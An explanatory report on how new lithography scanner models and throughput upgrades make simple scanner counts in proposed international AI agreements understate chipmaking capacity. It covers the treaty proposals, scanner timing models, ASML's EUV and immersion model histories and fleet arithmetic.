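# How new scanner models and throughput upgrades make counts of chipmaking tools go out of date

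## Why scanners would be counted, and what a count assumes

A lithography scanner is a machine that prints the pattern of a computer chip onto a disc of silicon. Chipmakers need scanners to mass-produce advanced chips, including the processors that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, supplies the most advanced type of scanner. Researchers who draft international agreements on AI have therefore proposed monitoring these machines as well as the chips. The simplest scheme would have each state declare how many scanners it owns and let inspectors count them. But the number of scanners only partly determines how many chips a factory can produce. Newer models are generally faster, and ASML sells upgrades that speed up installed machines. A state can therefore gain chipmaking capacity by replacing or upgrading its scanners while its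 count stays the same.

### What a scanner does in a fab

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, turns blank silicon wafers into wafers that each carry many copies of a chip. The work takes hundreds of steps on dozens of different machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab, and the most expensive scanners cost nearly $400 million each.

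Before a wafer reaches the scanner, another machine coats it with resist, a film that reacts to light. The scanner then projects the image of a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, onto a small rectangle of the wafer called a field. It repeats this field by field until it has covered the wafer. Other machines develop the resist and then add or remove material wherever the pattern leaves the surface uncovered.

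That completes one patterned layer. A chip is a stack of these layers, with transistors at the bottom and many levels of wiring above. The wafer goes back to a scanner for each patterned layer, and each trip, which uses a different mask, is called a wafer pass. Some layers need several passes because their lines are too close together to print at once, so engineers split the pattern between masks. An advanced wafer makes dozens of passes before it is finished.

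Chipmakers use two kinds of scanner for advanced chips. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. The shorter wavelength prints finer detail, so one EUV pass can replace several immersion passes on the most demanding layers. Leading fabs use EUV for those layers and DUV for the rest. A fab with no EUV machines can still make nearly cutting-edge chips by using more immersion passes, so a declaration that covered only EUV machines would miss some of the relevant capacity.

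Engineers state a scanner's speed in wafers per hour (wph), the number of wafer passes it completes in an hour of running. A manufacturer's brochure gives the rated throughput, which holds only under stated conditions. One condition is the dose, the light energy each unit of wafer area receives. A common reference dose is 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and a fab that needs a higher dose will usually get fewer wafers per hour. Two machines with the same model name can also differ in configuration, meaning the hardware modules, software version and enabled options each has on a given date.

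### What the proposals ask for

Scanners appeal to treaty drafters partly because there are so few of them. There were only about 150 EUV scanners in 2022, and each is too large to carry away by hand. By comparison, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of proposals for AI agreements, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands and possibly millions have no known owner.

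The fullest treaty language comes from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article VI, a new International Superintelligence Agency would monitor the fabs that make AI chips and "key inputs to chip production". The agency would track every new AI chip until it was in a declared data centre, and would watch for supply chains outside its view. The draft leaves the definitions and monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Its notes give EUV machines as an example of a key input worth monitoring from the start, but Article VI contains no further detail about scanners.

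The same drafters are much more exact about chips. Under Article V, each state would have to submit a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days and then update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The draft has no equivalent register for the machines that make the chips, which is a little odd, because the drafters regard the machines as the greater long-term danger. They would normally let member states sell chips to one another but would require a case-by-case assessment for sales of chipmaking equipment. They reason that a chip lasts a few years but a production line keeps producing, and that a state might join the treaty, build up a supply chain and then leave.

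A speed upgrade adds to the capacity that worries them, but it is unclear whether Article VI would cover one. New hardware might count as a transfer of "AI chip manufacturing equipment" while a licence key that unlocks a faster mode might not, depending on the missing definitions. Article VIII also lists advances in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips as restricted research, which could slow the development of faster scanners but would do little about an upgrade already on sale.

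A later version of the text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds a power to limit the total number of AI chips made each year. The limit is meant to keep any state from building up enough spare production capacity for a rapid "breakout", a dash to build dangerous AI before others can stop it. To use this power sensibly, a council would need a decent estimate of each state's capacity. The agreement again leaves the monitoring methods to an annex.

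Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, come closest to using a bare count. They suggest that inspectors visiting a fab could work out an upper bound on the chips it could make from simple measures, such as its floor area or "the number of lithography machines". They add that inspectors could tell what kind of chips the fab can produce from the presence of EUV machines. They don't ask for model names, speeds or service records.

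Other authors would monitor chipmaking for different reasons. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues focus mainly on checking what computations data centres run. They identify ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC as choke points in the supply chain, and they treat fabrication as a place to confirm that chips match their expected designs, which an inspector can do without knowing how fast any scanner runs. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that tracking where EUV machines are could help prevent covert chip production for years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) does consider quantity, and suggests that fab inspections could check, among other things, that a plant keeps to a maximum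 number of chips.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which is older than any of these, comes closest to describing a technical record of each machine. In an appendix, Baker imagines an agreement under which states regularly report the locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their advanced AI chips "and of the machines that make them". He stresses that this is an illustration, not a policy suggestion. "Technical specifications" could include wafers per hour, and "regularly" could mean often enough to pick up an upgrade, but he defines neither.

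None of these passages on chip production mentions upgrades to scanners already in a fab. The omission is understandable, because most of the passages come from surveys of a wide field, and most of the proposals rely chiefly on tracking the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten count six of eight proposals that include tracking of chip production, three that include fab inspections and two that include production caps. Their table has no separate row for a register of chipmaking machines, but they note that tracking such equipment would strengthen controls on fabs.

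### From a count to a number of chips

Anyone who turns a number of scanners into a number of chips has to go through a short chain of arithmetic:

**annual wafers = sum over machines of (wph × hours available × share of time used) ÷ passes per wafer**

**annual chips = annual wafers × dies per wafer × yield**

"Hours available" are the hours in a year when the machine is fit to run, and the share of time used is the fraction of those hours when it has wafers to expose. A die is one chip's worth of patterned silicon, and yield is the fraction of dies that work. EUV and immersion machines need separate totals, each divided by the number of passes the process requires on that type of machine. The smaller result is the fab's maximum output, because each wafer needs all its passes on both types.

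A hypothetical fab has ten EUV scanners, and EUV limits its output. The values below are round numbers for illustration.

| Term | Value | What can change it while the count stays at ten |
|---|---|---|
| Number of machines | 10 | Nothing; this is the declared figure |
| Wafers per hour | 150 | A newer model in place of an old one, a field upgrade, a different dose |
| Hours available per year | 7,500 | More reliable parts, quicker repairs |
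| Share of that time used | 80% | More orders, a steadier supply of wafers from other machines |
| EUV passes per wafer | 20 | A new manufacturing process |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | A larger or smaller chip design |
| Yield | 70% | Fewer defects as the fab gains experience |

The ten machines complete 9 million passes a year, which is enough for 450,000 wafers and, after yield, 18.9 million chips. A count gives only the top row. An analyst with only the count must fill in the other six values and hold them constant from one declaration to the next.

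Of the six terms, only speed and availability are properties of the scanner, so those are the two that a declaration about machines could reasonably be expected to cover. Passes, dies and yield depend on what the fab is making and how well it makes it, and the share of time used depends on the whole plant.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, a 2023 forecasting paper, estimates how many AI-chip wafers the world could make if half of its EUV-based supply chain switched to the task. It cites about 150 EUV systems and a single speed of about 160 wafers per hour, and uses what it calls rough guesses to arrive at roughly 2 million wafers a year. At that speed, 150 machines running every hour of the year would complete 210 million passes, and half of them would complete 105 million. The remaining terms in the calculation must therefore divide that 105 million by about 50. This divisor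 is very uncertain, far more so than the speed.

Speed still matters because estimated output is proportional to it. If throughput rises from 160 to 200 wafers per hour and nothing else changes, the estimate rises from 2 million wafers to 2.5 million without any new machines. The percentage increase is the same however many passes each wafer needs. An inspector who didn't know the number of passes could not calculate how many wafers a fab makes, but could still determine that its scanning capacity had grown by a quarter, provided that someone had recorded the speeds before and after.

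### Drift and concealment

Drift is the growing gap between the capacity that analysts infer from an old declaration and the capacity that the same number of machines now has. Suppose the invented fab upgrades all ten scanners from 150 to 180 wafers per hour. If the rest of the plant can keep up, it now makes 540,000 wafers a year, as many as twelve of the old machines would have made, although its declaration of ten scanners is still correct.

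If the average speed of a country's scanners rose by 5 percent a year, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, then after five years real capacity would be 28 percent above an estimate based on the original speed, and after ten years it would be 63 percent above. Ignoring these increases also hides the trend they cause, which a wrong starting figure does not. An analyst who assumes 160 wafers per hour when the truth is 140 will overstate capacity by the same proportion every year until someone corrects the figure, but can still see the trend.

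Concealment, by contrast, involves a false statement or a missing one. Baker lists the ways a state might secretly make chips: it could declare its machines but under-report what they produce, hide extra machines inside a declared fab, or build an undeclared fab. Wasil and colleagues' table of evasion techniques lists only one for fab inspections, "concealing unauthorized manufacturing capabilities". The remedies for concealment include satellite images, surprise inspections and searches for hidden rooms. None of these would find drift, because drift involves no concealment. An inspector with a list of ten serial numbers will find ten scanners, and more frequent counts will give the same result. Of the measures Baker describes, instruments on the machines that monitor production directly would be the most useful for detecting drift, but they are much more intrusive than a count.

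Drift can also make concealment easier. Monitors who believe that the fab can produce at most 450,000 wafers a year will see nothing wrong when its operator reports 450,000. If the fab can actually produce 540,000, the operator could secretly ship up to 90,000 wafers a year without contradicting the scanner count, and monitors would have to rely on chip tracking alone to detect them. Hiding those wafers would break the agreement, but buying the upgrade would not if the agreement covered only the number of machines.

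## What sets a scanner's wafers per hour

When the invented fab's ten scanners went from 150 to 180 wafers per hour, the time each machine spent on a wafer fell from 24 seconds to 20. Every gain in throughput comes from cutting the time per wafer. How much time can be cut depends on the light source, the moving parts, the pattern on the wafer and the machines next to the scanner, so the same improvement can raise throughput a lot in one fab and very little in another.

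### One wafer's path through the machine

ASML's scanners have two moving tables, called stages, and each carries one wafer. Timings (2021), in *TWINSCAN*, a company history of the design, describes the cycle. While the scanner exposes the wafer on the first stage, a robot loads another onto the second stage, and sensors align that wafer and map its surface. The stages then swap places. The newly measured wafer goes under the lens, and the robot unloads the finished one and brings in the next.

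The map is necessary because the lens keeps the image sharp over a depth of only a few hundred nanometres. According to Design News' *A Speedy Machine for Wafer Makers* (2003), measuring almost doubles the time a wafer spends at the machine. With two stages, one wafer is measured while another is exposed, so measuring delays output only if it takes longer than the exposure. Faster scanners leave less time for measuring. At 220 wafers per hour, a new wafer has to be ready every 16.4 seconds.

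The light passes through a narrow slit because a lens large enough to project a whole field at once would be too expensive. During a scan, the mask moves across the slit in one direction while the wafer moves in the other, until the whole pattern is on the wafer. The stage then steps to the next field and scans again. The largest field is 26 by 33 millimetres, and a common test layout covers a 300-millimetre wafer with 96 fields of that size. The pattern on the mask is larger than its image, so the mask must travel farther and faster than the wafer. ASML's *Mechanics &amp; mechatronics* gives accelerations of 15 g for the mask and 5 g for the wafer, where g is the acceleration of a falling object.

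### The timing model

These steps give a simple formula:

**seconds per wafer = fixed overhead + number of fields × (scan time + step time)**

**wafers per hour = 3,600 ÷ seconds per wafer**

The fixed overhead is the time taken by steps that happen once per wafer, mainly the stage swap. *Laser-produced plasma source productivity*, Hosler's capacity model from the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, also includes an overhead for each batch, which can be spread over the wafers in the batch.

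Scan time is the length of the scan divided by its speed. The stages set one ceiling on that speed, because they can move only so fast and still place the pattern accurately. The light sets another. A point on the wafer collects light only while it is under the slit, and it must collect the full dose in that time:

**fastest scan the light allows = light intensity at the wafer × height of the slit ÷ dose**

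Doubling the dose halves the maximum scan speed that the light allows. The stages also have a maximum speed, and the scanner can't scan faster than the lower of the two limits. Raising only the higher limit, whether with more light or faster stages, doesn't increase the scan speed.

Even when both ceilings are high, the fastest scan does not always finish first, because the stage needs time to get up to speed and to brake. Chang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Lithography scanner throughput*, a patent that belongs to TSMC, choose the speed by weighing scan time against acceleration time. The equations in the application, *Lithography scanner throughput* (2025), reduce to this:

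**time per field = L ÷ v + 2v ÷ a + a constant**

Here L is the scan length, v the scan speed and a the acceleration. As the speed rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows, and their sum is smallest when v equals the square root of aL/2. In the application's example, a field 12 millimetres long takes the least time at 300 millimetres per second, even on a machine that can reach 500, which implies an acceleration of 15 metres per second squared. Leaving out the constant, the field takes 0.080 seconds at the lower speed and 0.091 at the higher one. With the same acceleration, the best speed for a full 33-millimetre field would be almost exactly 500 millimetres per second.

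Short scans occur at the edge of the wafer, where part of the field falls off the silicon. Control software can finish the wafer sooner by slowing those scans, with no new hardware. A patent does not prove that TSMC runs its scanners this way, but TSMC uses scanners and does not make them, so a fab could conceivably gain some speed without buying anything from ASML.

### A worked example

Manufacturers rarely publish the overhead or the time per field, but two ratings for one machine at different field counts are enough to estimate both. ASML (2011) gave two such ratings for its NXT:1950i immersion scanner with a new upgrade package. A "shot" in its figures is the exposure of one field.

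| | 125 shots | 96 shots |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 200 | 230 |
| Seconds per wafer | 18.0 | 15.65 |

Exposing 96 shots on a wafer instead of 125 saves 2.35 seconds, or about 0.08 seconds per shot. At that rate, 125 shots take 10.1 of the wafer's 18 seconds, and the other 7.9 seconds are overhead. Overhead is about half of the total time for the 96-shot wafer.

The published rates are round numbers. If each could be off by 2.5 wafers per hour, the time per shot could be anywhere from 0.067 to 0.095 seconds and the overhead from 6.4 to 9.4 seconds. The calculation also assumes the same conditions for both wafers, including dose and time per shot. A layout with more shots normally has smaller fields. If the fields are only narrower, the scan length stays the same and the assumption holds. Hosler's model, for example, compares 26-by-33-millimetre fields with 18-by-33 ones. If the fields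 are shorter in the direction of the scan, the two wafers have different shot times and the split between shot time and overhead is less reliable.

This rough split shows where time could be saved. Cutting one second of overhead would raise the 96-shot rate from 230 to about 246 wafers per hour. Saving the same second during exposure would require every shot to take 13 percent less time.

### Why immersion scanners gain most from faster stages

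A laser supplies the light in an immersion scanner, and it is usually strong enough that the mechanical steps take up much of the time. One laser described by Nikon Precision runs at 60 watts for typical immersion work and can go up to 90 watts for higher doses or throughput. Typical layers therefore don't need the laser's full power, though demanding ones may.

Derbyshire (2008), who reported on ASML's then-new NXT scanners, writes that resist sensitivity and the laser limit scan speed, while stage acceleration limits how quickly the machine can swap wafers and move between positions. In earlier models, the stages ran on guide rails, and one had to wait for the other to get out of the way. For the NXT, ASML switched to magnetically levitated stages that weighed 66 percent less. Throughput initially rose by 30 percent, and much of the gain came from a quicker swap.

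ASML took the same approach with a later immersion model. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* attributes an extra 400 to 500 wafers per day to shorter overheads, and describes a stage with a more powerful motor. The machine is rated at 295 wafers per hour, or 12.2 seconds per wafer. A stronger laser would speed up such a machine only on layers where the dose limits scan speed.

### Why light matters more in EUV

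EUV light is much harder to deliver. Almost every material absorbs it, so the scanner has to use mirrors instead of lenses, and every mirror loses part of the beam. Ota, Watanabe and colleagues calculated these losses for a planned scanner in a chapter published with Bakshi's *EUV Source Technology*, some years before EUV machines went into production. The source delivers 115 watts. Of that, 37 percent is lost to worn components, and the mirrors that shape the beam pass on only 8.4 percent of what remains. The mask reflects 65 percent, and the six projection mirrors, with some smaller losses, pass on 8.1 percent. About 0.32 watts reaches the wafer.

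At the dose the planners had in mind, 5 mJ/cm², exposing a wafer takes 2.9 joules, which the beam delivers in 9 seconds. Stage movements take another 27 seconds, so each wafer takes 36 seconds and the scanner processes 100 per hour. Doubling the source power would save only 4.5 seconds per wafer and bring the rate to 114. But if the dose is 30 mJ/cm², exposure takes 54 seconds and the rate falls to 44. At that dose, doubling the power raises the rate by half, to 67.

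Better mirrors have the same effect as a stronger source, and small gains in reflectivity multiply from mirror to mirror. If each of the six projection mirrors reflected 70 percent of the light instead of the 67.5 percent given in the chapter, 24 percent more light would reach the wafer.

Doses ended up well above 5 mJ/cm² because EUV photons carry a lot of energy, so a given dose contains few of them. *High NA EUV*, a set of ASML slides (van Schoot, 2022), gives the example of a hole 10 nanometres wide, which gets about 1,000 photons at 20 mJ/cm². The resist absorbs 300 of them, and only about 100 determine where the edge of the hole falls. Random variation in such a small number can leave a hole misshapen or closed. The resists compared in the slides needed 40 to 65 mJ/cm² for dense patterns, although a fab can sometimes lower its doses.

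The slides also give the rates of two scanners at two doses. The last column below is an estimate from those rates.

| Scanner | 20 mJ/cm² | 30 mJ/cm² | 60 mJ/cm² (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400C | 170 wph | 135 wph | 68–83 wph |
| NXE:3600D | 180 wph | 160 wph | 80–120 wph |

The lower estimate assumes that the total time per wafer doubles when the dose doubles from 30 to 60 mJ/cm². The upper estimate assumes that each extra unit of dose adds as many seconds as it did between 20 and 30 mJ/cm². That is probably too optimistic, because the stages may still have limited throughput at the low end of that range. So a scanner sold as a 160-wafer-per-hour machine may process no more than 120 an hour on a high-dose layer, and possibly only 80.

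An older rule of thumb is that throughput is proportional to source power and inversely proportional to dose. Semiconductor Engineering's *What do improvements in resist sensitivity mean for EUV's commercial viability?* derives it from a model by the lithography expert Chris Mack, in which overhead is very small. If 80 watts gives 50 wafers per hour at 15 mJ/cm², then 60 mJ/cm² requires 320 watts for the same rate. The rule suited scanners with weak sources, but when the source is strong, overhead takes up a larger share of the time and dose matters less. Under the rule, the NXE:3600D's throughput would fall from 180 to 120 wafers per hour as the dose rises from 20 to 30 mJ/cm², but it actually falls to 160.

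The stage limits throughput at low doses and the source limits it at high ones, according to Chen's *NXE:3400C (EUV) throughput vs. dose*, a forum post about ASML's own curves. Replacing a 250-watt source with a 350-watt one would give the same rate at a 40 percent higher dose. ASML's engineers therefore plot throughput against source power divided by dose. In one such chart, in *High-NA EUV lithography enabling Moore's law in the next decade*, van Schoot, Troost and colleagues (2017) calculated that their planned high-NA scanner, a type of EUV machine that prints finer detail, would need 500 watts to expose 150 wafers an hour at 60 mJ/cm². Even with a 500-watt source, an EUV scanner exposes fewer than 100 wafers an hour once the dose passes 100 mJ/cm², according to SemiWiki.

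### Moving from one limit to the next

More light alone stops helping once the stages reach their top speed or the wafer handler can't supply wafers fast enough. The NXE:3800E, ASML's successor to the NXE:3600D, needed changes to all three: the light source, the stages and the handler. Hummler (2024), in *High-power EUV light sources (&gt;500w) for high throughput*, credits its extra 60 wafers per hour to a source of more than 500 watts. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* gives more of the credit to a new lower module with faster stages and a new wafer handler. These explanations are compatible. Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*, list the source, both stages and the handler among the parts ASML changed to reach 220 wafers per hour, and a machine with only some of those changes would presumably have been slower.

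Changing a single part can still raise throughput where there is room for improvement. Maas and colleagues report that a more reflective collector, the mirror that gathers light inside the source, raised an NXE:3600D at ASML to 185 wafers per hour. That is 16 percent above the model's rating of 160, but the collector may have added only about 4 percent, because van Schoot's slides show that ASML had already reached 178 in its own factory.

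Making the stages faster can require rebuilding the scanner's moving parts. The high-NA scanner prints fields half the usual size, so it needs 188 of them per wafer and has to start and stop far more often. To keep up its speed, ASML planned to double the acceleration of the wafer stage and quadruple that of the mask stage. Van Schoot and colleagues show that motor power rises with the square of mass times acceleration, so the same mask stage and motor would need sixteen times the power. The engineers proposed a lighter stage and better motors instead. An inspector has some chance of noticing new parts like these, but would see no sign of a change to the software that controls the scan.

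### Why two ratings may not be comparable

A wafers-per-hour figure means little without the dose and the field count. According to van Schoot's figures, the NXE:3600D is 6 percent faster than the NXE:3400C at 20 mJ/cm² and 19 percent faster at 30 mJ/cm². An analyst estimating the growth in a fab's capacity would have to know which dose was closer to the fab's own.

Differences in shot count also make the ratings of immersion scanners hard to compare. Nikon's *Products archive* rates an older scanner at 200 wafers per hour with 125 shots per wafer and a later one at 250 with 96. ASML's NXT:1950i went from 200 to 230 wafers per hour with that change in shot count alone. If Nikon's machines respond similarly, the later one is only about 9 percent faster at the same shot count, although its rating is 25 percent higher.

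Throughput also depends on whether the fab protects the mask with a pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps dust off the pattern. In an EUV scanner, light crosses the pellicle twice, on its way to the mask and back, so a membrane that transmits 83 percent of the light per pass transmits only 69 percent in all. CDRinfo reported in *SPIE* (2018) that an earlier EUV scanner, tested at 20 mJ/cm² and 96 fields, processed 140 wafers per hour without a pellicle and 100 with one. Output fell almost in proportion to the light, as the timing model predicts for a scanner with a weak source.

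Doses also can't be compared across types of machine, because resists for different wavelengths need different amounts of light. ASML's *TWINSCAN XT:260*, a scanner with a mercury lamp, is rated at 270 wafers per hour at 340 mJ/cm², more than eleven times the reference dose for EUV, but this doesn't mean it could replace an EUV scanner.

A state could therefore mislead without declaring a false number. It could report its scanners' speeds at a high dose and a high field count one year, then switch to a lower dose and field count when it wanted to show that a new purchase had replaced lost capacity. Fixing one dose and one field count for each type of scanner would prevent this. The figure still wouldn't predict a fab's output, but it would show whether the machine had become faster.

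### The track beside the scanner

Fabs normally connect each scanner to a track, the machine that coats and develops the wafers. Wafers pass from the track to the scanner and back, so the pair can run no faster than the slower machine. The track's speed depends on its longest step, according to Solid State Technology's *An efficient low-defectivity process for 193nm resist development* (2007), so a resist that takes longer to develop can also slow the scanner.

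Silicon Semiconductor's *High speed coating* describes a fast track, the Sokudo Duo, that processes 250 to 300 wafers per hour depending on its configuration. An immersion scanner rated at 295 wafers per hour would deliver at most 250 if connected to the 250-wafer version. Upgrading the scanner further would not raise output, but a faster track could raise it by up to 18 percent with no change to the scanner. A register of scanners would miss that gain, though it would record the scanner upgrade that had no effect on output.

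The track's speed has mostly not limited EUV scanners, which expose 160 or 220 wafers an hour while a track can handle 250. That may change, because heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML expects its scanners to reach 330 wafers per hour by 2030 with a 1,000-watt source, more than even the faster Sokudo version could handle. Kao and Chen's *Method of identifying bottlenecks and improving throughput in wafer processing equipment* proposes timing each segment of a wafer's trip separately to find which part is slowing a particular line. An inspector with access to those timings could tell whether a faster scanner had increased the combined output of the scanner and track.

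## What each new scanner model added

Between 2019 and 2026, the rated speed of ASML's main EUV scanner rose 70 percent, from 135 to 230 wafers per hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm², and the next model should reach 260. Counting machines does not capture these gains. ASML's published ratings can also mislead, because the company changed the dose it uses for them partway through the series.

### The EUV line at one dose

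These scanners belong to the NXE family and have a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.33. NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus onto the wafer, and a wider cone prints finer detail. ASML now also sells a few EUV machines with an NA of 0.55, so engineers call the NXE machines low-NA and the newer ones high-NA.

ASML built the NXE:3400C to succeed the NXE:3400B, for volume production from the second half of 2019. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C* specifies a throughput of at least 170 wafers per hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm², and attributes it partly to improvements to the light source. The NXE:3600D followed in 2021, rated at 160 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm². Because the two ratings use different doses, a register that listed only the speeds would make the newer machine look 6 percent slower.

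ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* lists that scanner as 15 to 20 percent more productive than the 3400C at a dose of 30 mJ/cm². Since the 3600D processes 160 wafers per hour at that dose, the 3400C would process 133 to 139, which is consistent with ASML's own figure of at least 135.

| Model | ASML's rating | Wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm² | Seconds per wafer | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
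| NXE:3400C (2019) | 170 at 20 mJ/cm² | 135 | 26.7 | |
| NXE:3600D (2021) | 160 at 30 mJ/cm² | 160 | 22.5 | 19% |
| NXE:3800E at launch (2024) | 195 at 30 mJ/cm² | 195 | 18.5 | 22% |
| NXE:3800E, original full specification | 220 at 30 mJ/cm² | 220 | 16.4 | 13% |
| NXE:3800E from 2026 | 230 | 230 | 15.7 | 5% |
| NXE:3800F (planned for 2027) | 260 | 260 | 13.8 | 13% |

The last two rows assume that ASML still rates its machines at 30 mJ/cm². On that assumption, the speed of the newest model rises by about 8.5 percent a year from the 3400C to the 3800F. The average speed of a country's scanners normally rises more slowly, because older machines remain in use.

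The 3800E has three rows because its speed has changed twice under the same name. The slowest and fastest versions differ by 18 percent, almost as much as the 3400C and the 3600D do. A list of model names would therefore miss some of the growth in speed, particularly since ASML also offers the latest increase for 3800Es already in fabs.

### How the NXE:3800E gained its speed

Early news reports gave different speeds for the 3800E. Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* reported that it processed more than 195 wafers per hour and would reach 220 with a throughput upgrade. Van Gerven's *ASML’s high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* reported that it could process more than 220, up from 160 for the 3600D at the same dose. The reports are compatible if the lower figure describes the machine at delivery and the higher one its full specification.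 An analyst who used 220 for a machine still running at 195 would overstate its capacity by 13 percent.

Most of the 3800E's improvement came from its higher-power light source and its bottom module, which has a new wafer handler and faster stages. ASML also uses both in its high-NA EXE series.

The 3600D's ratings suggest that a stronger light source alone would not have raised throughput to 220 wafers per hour. That machine exposes 180 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 160 at 30 mJ/cm². Providing 50% more light should have the same effect on speed as cutting the dose from 30 to 20, so it would raise throughput at the higher dose from 160 to about 180, a third of the way to 220. Each further increase in light would bring a smaller gain, so improvements to the handler and stages probably supplied most of the rest.

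ASML developed these stages because of a problem with high-NA optics. As van Gerven explains, a wider cone of light strikes the mirrors at a wider range of angles, and EUV mirrors reflect less light at some angles than at others. ASML avoided the loss by making the optics shrink the image of the mask more strongly. This halves the size of the field, which makes the faster stages necessary. A low-NA machine with the same stages still exposes only the usual 96 fields, so it finishes the wafer sooner.

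None of this changes the finest pattern the machine can print. The standard formula for resolution is:

**resolution = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA**

Here k₁ depends on the manufacturing process and how the scanner lights the mask. For the 3400C, ASML gives a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, an NA of 0.33 and a resolution of 13 nanometres, which makes k₁ about 0.32. With the same k₁, an NA of 0.55 would give a resolution of about 8 nanometres. Stage speed, the wafer handler and source power don't appear in the formula. A register that listed each machine as "EUV, 13 nanometres" would give a 3400C and a newer 3800E the same entry, although the 3800E is up to 70 percent faster.

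Van Gerven reports that overlay error, the misalignment between one layer and the next, also fell from 1.1 nanometres on the 3600D to 0.9 on the 3800E. Better alignment helps a fab make more advanced chips and could improve its yield, so the change of model may raise output by more than the gain in wafers per hour.

### The NXE:3800F

ASML (2026) told investors in April that it had raised the 3800F's specification from 250 to 260 wafers per hour. It planned to start shipping the model in 2027 and to reach full volume in 2028. Tom's Hardware had earlier expected the next low-NA scanner around 2026, under the name NXE:4000F. Because the date and specification of an unreleased scanner can change, a treaty that assigned speeds to future models in advance would need a way to correct them.

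Prices could help inspectors check a declared speed. An analyst on the April call asked whether the 3800F would cost about 15 percent more than the 3800E, in line with its higher throughput. According to Dolphin Research's *ASML (Trans)* (2026), the company replied that price had historically been strongly correlated with throughput and that the analyst's estimate should not be far off. An invoice well above the usual price for a model might therefore point to a faster configuration. But this check will become less reliable when the prices of some machines rise for reasons unrelated to speed. AlphaSense's *ASML Holding NV Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October results call, reports price increases that reflect demand for AI chips and begin to take effect in 2027.

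### High-NA machines and the number of passes

ASML's high-NA models, the EXE:5000 and EXE:5200B, raise a different problem because one pass on these machines can replace several on a low-NA machine. ASML reported in April that chipmakers had shown cases where a single high-NA exposure replaced three or four low-NA ones. In a video interview the same month, ASML (2026) said that the number of process steps could fall from 100 to 10.

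In the invented fab with ten low-NA scanners, a high-NA machine could add more output than another low-NA scanner, even at a lower speed. The ten scanners complete 9 million passes a year, and each wafer needs 20 passes, so the fab makes 450,000 wafers a year. If one layer takes three of those passes and the fab buys a high-NA machine to print it in one, the old scanners need to make only 17 passes per wafer, which lets them process about 529,000 wafers a year. With the same hours and share of time in use as the others, the new machine needs to run at only about 88 wafers per hour to print its layer on all of them. It would add about 79,000 wafers a year at about 60 percent of the speed of an eleventh low-NA scanner, which would add 45,000 at 150 wafers per hour.

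A declaration can't solve this by counting every high-NA machine as three ordinary ones, because moving a layer to a high-NA machine saves no passes if a low-NA machine can already print it in one. Intel can print some layers of 18A, one of its most advanced processes, on either type of scanner, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). The right conversion factor can therefore differ between layers, and an inspector would need to know which layers a fab prints on which machines. The examples with three or four passes are also favourable ones, since chipmakers chose them to demonstrate uses for the new machines and ASML, which sells the machines, repeated them.

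High-NA scanners have had little effect on world capacity so far. ASML sold four in the first nine months of 2026, against about 65 low-NA machines planned for the full year. That could change within a few years, since AlphaSense reports that Samsung plans to introduce high-NA into volume production in 2028 and TSMC in 2030. On the July results call, an analyst cited TSMC's view that the machines were too expensive, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). ASML replied that they would become cost-effective as the technology matured.

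### Immersion scanners

Immersion scanners have gained speed more slowly than the low-NA EUV line, which gained 70 percent in seven years. ASML's 2011 upgrade package brought the NXT:1950i to 230 wafers per hour with 96 fields per wafer. The later NXT:2050i is rated at 295, which is 28 percent higher if the conditions are comparable. AlphaSense gives 330 for the next generation, another 12 percent.

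An old count of immersion machines would therefore go out of date more slowly as new models arrive, though it could still be badly out of date for a fab that replaced very old machines. There are also more purchases to track, because ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026, twice the number of low-NA EUV machines.

### Growth and replacement

A country can add new scanner models to its fleet or replace older machines with them. The table shows both cases for a hypothetical fleet of ten 3400Cs, with each new 3800E processing 230 wafers per hour.

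| Change to the fleet | Machines | Combined wafers per hour | Change in count | Change in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,350 | | |
| Add five 3800Es | 15 | 2,500 | +50% | +85% |
| Replace five 3400Cs | 10 | 1,825 | 0 | +35% |
| Replace all ten | 10 | 2,300 | 0 | +70% |

An analyst who has only the count will notice when a chipmaker adds new scanners, but will underestimate how much they increase output. The analyst won't notice when new scanners replace old ones, because the count stays the same.

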